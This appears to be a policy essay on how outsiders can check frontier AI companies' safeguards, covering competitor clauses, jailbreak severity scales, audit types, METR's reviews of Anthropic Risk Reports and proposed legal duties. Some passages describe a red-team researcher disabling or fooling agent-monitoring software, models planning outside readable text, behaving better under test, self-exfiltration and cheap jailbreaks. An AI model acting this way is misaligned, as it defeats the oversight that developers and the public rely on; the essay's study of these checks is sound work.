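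- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction. It will delay its own work as needed until it does.
- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

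The first two conditions became more pressing when Anthropic placed itself over that threshold in the November 2026 filing that Zinner quotes. Whether either now applies depends on facts about other companies that outsiders mostly cannot see. Anthropic writes that it too will often lack the information to tell whether a condition is met and will have to use its best judgment.

The promise to match competitors is especially unlikely to take effect, because it applies only if every relevant competitor has a strong argument. If there are four, and each independently has a 70 percent chance of convincing Anthropic, the chance that all four do is about 24 percent (0.7^4). One careless or secretive company would release Anthropic from the promise, even if the other three had better safeguards than Anthropic. If Anthropic expected SpaceXAI to have a highly capable model soon, FAR AI's results for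 Grok would be a reason to think that the condition is not met.

Google DeepMind also considers competitors, but in a way that can lower its requirements. It can accept weight security below its recommended level if its protection matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models. It may also conclude that releasing a model adds little risk if equally capable public models have few safeguards. If two companies each had SL2 security for models that need SL3, each could cite the other's security to call its own adequate, and neither would have a reason to improve.

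A sensible argument for this approach is that expensive security does little for the world if a thief can get an equally capable model elsewhere. Google DeepMind writes that its recommendations will be effective only if the whole field adopts them. But the argument holds only if a company knows how well others protect their models. If it underestimates their security, it will do less than it should and still believe that it has matched the field.

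Some of this information could become public through Anthropic's Risk Reports. If Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because its share of that risk is small, it has to describe how its capabilities and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors and explain how much the comparison affected its decision. Other companies could then dispute what it wrote about them.

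### A shared scale and the case for secrecy

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report published by GovAI, recommends that developers test their safeguards on shared benchmarks. Developers would report results for each type of biological risk and the share of harmless requests that the safeguards wrongly block. They would also report how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how much the model helps those who do. FAR AI's prices don't include this last measure.

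The GovAI report also recommends a separate rating for each major deployment, because a company may offer the same model with different safeguards on different platforms. Eventually, evaluators could combine results for classifiers, access controls and monitoring into "safeguard levels" for different threat actors.

How companies combine the levels of individual safeguards into an overall level would matter a lot. Suppose a company has level 4 classifiers but only level 1 vetting for users who are exempt from the classifiers. The average is 2.5, but an attacker who can pass the vetting faces only level 1 protection. The overall level for each threat actor should therefore be that of the least protected route open to that actor.

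Part of a shared scale already exists in draft. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic is drafting severity ratings for cybersecurity jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It modeled them on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. In September, OpenAI also said it was working with industry partners on a common rating system for jailbreaks. Such a system could settle some of the disputes that Gleave and co-authors describe, in which companies contest how serious a jailbreak is and decide for themselves when to fix it.

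FAR AI proposes a simpler approach, a minimum standard based on defenses that some developers already use. The standard would identify models that are vulnerable to attacks other companies can stop, without certifying the rest as secure. It is easier to agree on than a full scale because nobody has to decide how much residual risk is acceptable. Companies might prepare too narrowly for any shared test, but FAR AI held back some attacks that it could use later to check for this.

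The main objection to publishing more is that details help attackers. Anthropic reserves the right to remove information from its Risk Reports if people could exploit it to cause harm, which would cover a map of its network or a list of unmonitored accounts. Even a score alone can help an attacker, who can use FAR AI's prices to choose which model to try first.

For deployment safeguards, this is a weak reason for secrecy. Anyone with $58 could have found out that Grok was easy to jailbreak, and the published result gives SpaceXAI a strong reason to fix it. The case for secrecy is stronger for weight security, because a thief cannot easily find out whether a company is at SL2 or SL3 and may get caught trying. A published low score would spare the thief that effort and risk.

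Still, a security level reveals far less than a description of the controls behind it. Anthropic already publishes which attackers ASL-3 does not cover, and Google DeepMind publishes the security levels it recommends. A company could show the details to an assessor and publish only the level, the date, the systems covered and the assessor's name. If the level were too low, the assessor could delay publication for a fixed period to give the company time to improve. The company should not be able to extend that period, or it could keep a bad score secret indefinitely. METR has shown that four leading companies will give one assessor confidential access, but they have not yet let an assessor publish security levels next to their names.

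## What outside reviewers and auditors can check

Outsiders can check a company's safeguards in four ways. In a procedural audit, they check whether the company followed the steps in its own framework. In a controls audit, they check whether particular safeguards existed and operated over a period, usually several months. In adversarial testing, they attack the safeguards. In an external review, they read the company's argument that its safeguards are adequate, examine the evidence and publish an opinion on whether the conclusion follows. People loosely call all of these "audits", so a company that has passed one can sound as if it has passed the others.

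### Four checks and four claims

An adequacy rating contains four claims: that the safeguards exist, that they cover the relevant traffic and copies, that they are strong, and that together this is enough for the model's capabilities.

| Check | What outsiders ask | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural audit | Did the right people assess and approve the safeguards on time? | None directly |
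| Controls audit | Was each safeguard in place and working throughout the period? | Existence, and coverage if the auditors know every route to the model |
| Adversarial testing | How hard is each safeguard to beat? | Strength |
| External review | Does the rating follow from the evidence? | Adequacy |

A procedural audit mainly shows that a developer did the required work. In October 2024, Anthropic published a review of how well it had followed its policy in the first year. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late, and some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that both lapses posed minimal risk. An outsider could have caught the late evaluations by checking the dates. The missing techniques matter more in principle, because weak testing can make a dangerous model look safe, but judging how much they mattered takes someone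 who knows how to test models.

Controls auditors examine a period of time because safeguards can lapse. If a classifier is off for one week in a year, an auditor who inspects it on one random day has about a 2 percent chance (7/365) of noticing, while one who reads the year's logs should find the lapse easily. Anthropic's SOC 2 Type 2 certificate comes from this kind of audit, though the audit covered ordinary security controls.

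Coverage is harder to audit because auditors usually sample from a list that the company supplies. Suppose 5 percent of the listed routes to a model have no classifier. An auditor who checks 59 routes at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one unprotected route (1 − 0.95^59). If the only unprotected route is missing from the list, sampling the list cannot find it. Anthropic's feedback platforms were this kind of route in February 2026.

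Adversarial testers can measure the strength of safeguards directly, and governments have some of the best teams. Anthropic argues in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that public bounties bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams can find subtle attacks that require deep technical knowledge. UK AISI found jailbreaks that the bounty missed, which supports this argument.

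Even a clear test result needs interpretation. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how one of METR's researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehavior. Playing the part of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the researcher had planned the attacks in private notes, and METR thinks the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered those notes. Because a model does much of its planning in text that the company can read, METR concluded that current models would find the monitors very hard to beat. That conclusion assumes the attacker plans in readable text, which would not be true of a model that could plan without writing anything down.

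The last claim, that the safeguards are enough, is the hardest to audit. Suppose two reviewers accept all of a company's test results and agree that each serious attacker has a one-in-10,000 chance of getting through and causing a catastrophe. One reviewer expects 20 such attackers a year and the other expects 200, so they estimate the yearly risk at 0.2 percent and 2 percent. If the company's limit is 1 percent, they reach opposite verdicts. More tests of the classifiers would not settle the disagreement, because it is about how many people want to build weapons. Even if both reviewers estimated the risk at 0.2 percent, they might disagree about whether a product's large benefits make that risk tolerable.

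Financial auditors avoid much of this trouble because companies don't write their own accounting rules. AI companies mostly write their own standards, without including numbers. An external reviewer can still show that a company's evidence doesn't support its conclusion, even without judging how much risk is acceptable.

### METR's three reviews

METR has done this for three of Anthropic's risk assessments. All of them concern what models might do on their own or how much they might speed up research.

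| Review | Risk | View of Anthropic's conclusion | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed | A model might reason toward bad ends without writing it down |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed | The model might behave better when it recognizes a test |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Agreed, but found the evidence inadequate | A staff survey could not support the conclusion |

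Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) describes the first review, by METR, as a pilot for a possible future accountability process. Anthropic's policy did not yet require such a report, because the company had determined that Opus 4 was below the relevant threshold.

METR had good access by the standards of the field. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR staff read the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team and samples of the data behind the company's tests. They interviewed key employees and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report or its evidence. METR also had Anthropic fill in a checklist of assumptions that METR expected its own assessment to depend on, but it could not publish the answers. Most of this material came from Anthropic, so METR could notice contradictions and gaps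 more easily than false answers.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. It also read both versions of the report and found the redactions small, clearly marked and reasonable on balance. Readers of the public version could not have checked this themselves.

METR's review led Anthropic to revise the text. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. Anthropic addressed many of them, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute from an earlier model to Opus 4.

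In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", though it had more doubts than before. Some of the supporting claims were weak without further analysis, and Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed some minor misbehavior, so METR suspected that more had gone undetected. Anthropic sent METR a revised report on March 3, and METR expected the public version to be similar.

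The May review was the most critical. Anthropic had concluded that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of its tests of this ability had become too easy for its models, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticizes the survey in detail.

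The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. Sixteen people would have given the same answers whether they all thought the chance was 40 percent or one in a thousand. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1 percent, or letting people write in any number.

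The survey's wording also favored reassuring answers. It began by telling employees that the survey was a main input for "ruling out" the higher danger level, and a table heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". Five employees first gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not the employees who had given reassuring answers. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

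METR had two objections that a better survey would not fix. Anthropic had ruled out full automation of AI research, but AI could speed up progress dramatically while people still chose the overall direction. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields without arguing that models would become dangerous in AI research first.

METR therefore found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. It still agreed with the conclusion, because by then Opus 4.6 had been public for months without credible reports that it had automated any dangerous field, and METR had its own test results. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original report.

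In March, too, METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been public for weeks without major incidents. A company does not have that evidence when it decides whether to release a model, and may never have it for a model it uses only internally, such as the unreleased "Model 2" that Anthropic disclosed in August. METR's agreement after the fact therefore provides little support for how Anthropic made the decision.

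Anthropic made modest changes after the May review. METR (2026) had counted the misreported survey answer as a significant issue, but it dropped that complaint when it published an updated review, because it expected Anthropic to correct the public report. In the updated review, METR still found significant problems with the reasoning.

The review also took 52 days, from March 6, when METR began, to April 27, when it sent Anthropic its final versions. It covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models and explicitly excluded Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that Anthropic had by then. When a company releases models every few weeks, a careful review can easily be out of date by the time it is published.

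### Weapons and weight security

None of the three reviews rated Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons or its protection of model weights from theft. METR did not review the chemical and biological sections of the February report and acknowledged that it lacks expertise in those fields. A reader who knows only that "METR reviewed the Risk Report" could easily assume the review covered more than it did. The sabotage reviews did consider whether a model might copy itself out of the company, but that is only one way the weights could get out.

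The LessWrong post *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* is an outside review of Anthropic's finding that this model cannot replace a leading specialist in designing and deploying novel weapons. The reviewers agreed with the finding, using only public evidence, but were uneasy that it depended on possibly fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemical weapons. They also estimated that the human participants in one test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may have understated the model's ability.

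This review covers what the model can do, not whether the classifiers, vetting or security are adequate for it. It objects that Anthropic gave outsiders a near-final version of the model to assess other risks, such as autonomy, but disclosed no independent assessment for weapons. It calls for an assessor to see all the non-public data, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. It cites a report by the biosecurity organization SecureBio on a recent Anthropic Risk Report as a description of how this could work.

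### Anthropic's rules for external review

Anthropic's current policy requires external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one over the threshold for automated research, and is "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can make that finding.

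The redaction condition makes some sense, because anyone can criticize a report that hides nothing important. The capability condition is odder. A model could greatly help novices make biological weapons, and Anthropic could redact most of its reasoning about the safeguards, without having to bring in a reviewer. But once a review is required, every section must go to at least one reviewer, so if a model crosses the threshold for research, outsiders also see the weapons analysis and the security appendix.

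This may matter by mid-February 2027, when the Risk Report that follows August's is due. In the November filing that Zinner quotes, Anthropic said it was over the research threshold, although it did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met it. The company could argue that none of the models in its next report is highly capable, but it would need to address more than what its current models can do. Under the policy, the threshold is also met if the company expects the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly in large part because of automated research.

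In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an external review of all or part of any Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers. The company still selects the candidates and consults the board. Candidates need experience with tests for dangerous abilities, including the ways such tests can mislead. The reviewing organization, the individual reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individual reviewers and their superiors also may not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. The reviewer should not be a team whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

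Reviewers see much more of the text than the public does. Anthropic may withhold text from them only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, not merely because it is sensitive. A compulsory review of the August report would therefore have shown reviewers the six redacted caveats about security controls. Reviewers must not disclose confidential details but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how the company treated them. They also say whether they think the redactions were justified and whether any redacted text matters to their disagreements.

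The weak point of outside review is that it normally arrives after management has decided. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and then send it to the board and the trust. Reviewers receive it within a week of that, and Anthropic asks them to publish within 30 days. An unfavorable review can still embarrass the company or persuade the board to step in. Anthropic says it will try to schedule the outside review before the board's.

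Anthropic commissioned METR's May review voluntarily, but the review fell short of these terms. It covered only one section, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic did not use the veto and made no redactions, and METR wants future agreements to let the company redact text but not block publication. When a company has a veto, readers of a favorable review cannot know whether an unfavorable one would have been published.

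Anthropic has also promised that about once a year a third party will audit whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The policy limits this audit to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes" and does not require Anthropic to publish the result. An auditor could confirm that the right executives approved a Risk Report, that at least 200 employees received the full text and that the report came out on schedule. The February 2026 report could have passed all of these checks even if its rating for biological weapons were wrong.

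### Claude's review of the August report

When Anthropic published its August 2026 Risk Report, no outside body had reviewed it. The trust could have asked for a review but had not, and thezvi thinks it should at least ask for one next time.

The report included a review by one of the company's own models. According to The Next Web, Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, left out or over-redacted what the company knew. The model's review, which took 24 minutes, first disclosed the conflict of interest in having a Claude model review an assessment of Claude models, then described the text as candid and largely faithful.

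It also had three criticisms. First, one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Second, a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked into the training data. Third, Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that the model considered among the most informative about alignment, when it could have published a more abstract account. The model added that senior people had disagreed over whether to raise the risk rating. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worth addressing the first two in more detail.

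This is a new kind of evidence. One of the risks under assessment was that Claude models are misaligned, and a misaligned model would have a reason to call the report faithful, so the model's praise is weak evidence. Its criticisms are stronger evidence because they go against its own apparent interest and its maker's, and because staff could check them against the records. The model also searched material that no outside reviewer is known to have had, faster than any person could.

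But Anthropic chose the model, wrote its instructions and decided what to publish. An outside reviewer could give another developer's model the same access and write the instructions itself. That would keep the speed and remove most of the conflict of interest, but Anthropic would have to trust the reviewer with its Slack channels.

### Legal duties and proposals

So far, the law has not required a full external review. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to describe in a published framework how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. As signed, it does not require them to hire an auditor. The EU's *Code of Practice* goes further and calls for qualified independent evaluators to test models, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that look for an evaluator but cannot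 find one. Those evaluators mainly test what a model does, and the company still decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and defends that decision to the AI Office.

Anthropic (2026) proposed a much stronger rule for the United States in its June Advanced AI Framework. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Within six months of the law's passage, each would have to start regularly engaging at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted Risk Report and the most capable models, ask questions about the safeguards, and publish its own view of the risk in each category.

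Unlike Anthropic's policy, the proposal has no condition about automated research or redactions, so it would require more. The company wrote that "self-assessment is not enough" two months before it published a Risk Report that no outsider had reviewed. In the company's defense, the framework also acknowledges that a mature field of evaluators does not yet exist, and the company did more than its policy required by publishing its own review. But METR had already shown that reviewing at least part of a report was feasible.

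Under Anthropic's proposed rule for redactions, readers of the public version should be able to reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the company's information. This rule is unusually easy to test because an evaluator could have one team read only the public report, have another read everything, and compare their estimates. If the first team rates the risk low and the second rates it high, the redactions have failed, regardless of why each one was made.

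The framework leaves open how a government should act on the results. In one version, an agency could act if the developer's assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards, or if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access. It could seek fines, block new releases or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. The developer and the evaluator would then decide whether the safeguards are adequate, and the agency would enforce their judgment. This would protect companies from arbitrary officials, but it would also give each company a strong reason to seek a lenient evaluator.

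### Whether outside review can be independent

Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping". Suppose, for example, that five qualified evaluators each independently have a 30 percent chance of passing safeguards that are in fact inadequate. If a company can sound out all five before choosing, the chance that at least one would pass the safeguards is 83 percent (1 − 0.7^5). If an agency assigns one evaluator at random, the chance that the safeguards pass is 30 percent. Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigor of their public reasoning and randomly assign the highly rated ones in high-stakes cases. It also suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund and requiring waiting periods before their staff can take jobs at a developer.

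An evaluator that relies on a company's invitation may soften its criticism to get invited back, even if it takes no payment. METR's May review is some evidence against this, since METR publicly called its host's argument inadequate even though the host held a veto. But one case doesn't establish how other evaluators would behave, or how METR would behave if a release worth billions depended on its answer. A legal right of access would remove much of the problem, because the company could no longer withdraw access.

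Critics also object that reviewers see only what the company shows them. This was largely true of METR's reviews, and a reviewer who had read every document in February 2026 would still have found nothing about the feedback platforms. Companies can allow more access, as Anthropic did for the researcher who spent weeks inside the company. Someone with that access could test coverage directly instead of reading documents about it. Anthropic's proposed ban on intentionally false or materially misleading statements about required evaluations would also help, because a company that lied about those evaluations would risk a penalty.

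AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, has proposed AI Assurance Levels to show such differences. Brundage and colleagues (2026) describe four levels, from time-limited audits to continuous verification meant to work even if a company tries to deceive its auditors. With such a label, readers could tell whether an opinion was based on the company's documents or the reviewer's own inspection.

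The shortage of qualified people is harder to fix. A reviewer of biological safeguards needs to understand weapons, classifiers and how tests can mislead, and most people who know all three probably work for a developer or a government. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that it may divide a Risk Report among several reviewers, so a biosecurity group could review the weapons section and a security firm the appendix on weights. This makes a full review more practical, but reviewers who each read one section can miss dangers that involve several. The security firm might find that contractors can obtain a key to the models and consider it minor because no weights are at risk, while the biosecurity group rates the classifiers excellent without learning that the key bypasses them. To catch such problems, at least one reviewer would need to read the whole report.

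The need for secrecy is a weaker objection to outside review than to publication, because a company can show an evaluator its network plans without making them public, as banks and weapons makers do with their inspectors. But every evaluator with access becomes another target for thieves, so Anthropic wants evaluators to have security that matches the sensitivity of what they can reach. A small nonprofit would struggle to protect material that a state might try to steal, so a government agency may be a better reviewer of the security of model weights. Under Anthropic's proposal, the agency would also learn what kinds of problems penetration tests had found and how far the company had got in fixing them.

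An agency could also take over the review of the argument, and Anthropic would ideally like governments to build the capacity to do this. The agency would have its own biases, since officials may want to use a model for defense or fear being blamed for an accident. But estimating how many attackers to expect is partly a job for intelligence services, and deciding how much risk the public should bear is a political matter. A government has a better claim to do both than a company or a nonprofit the company chose.
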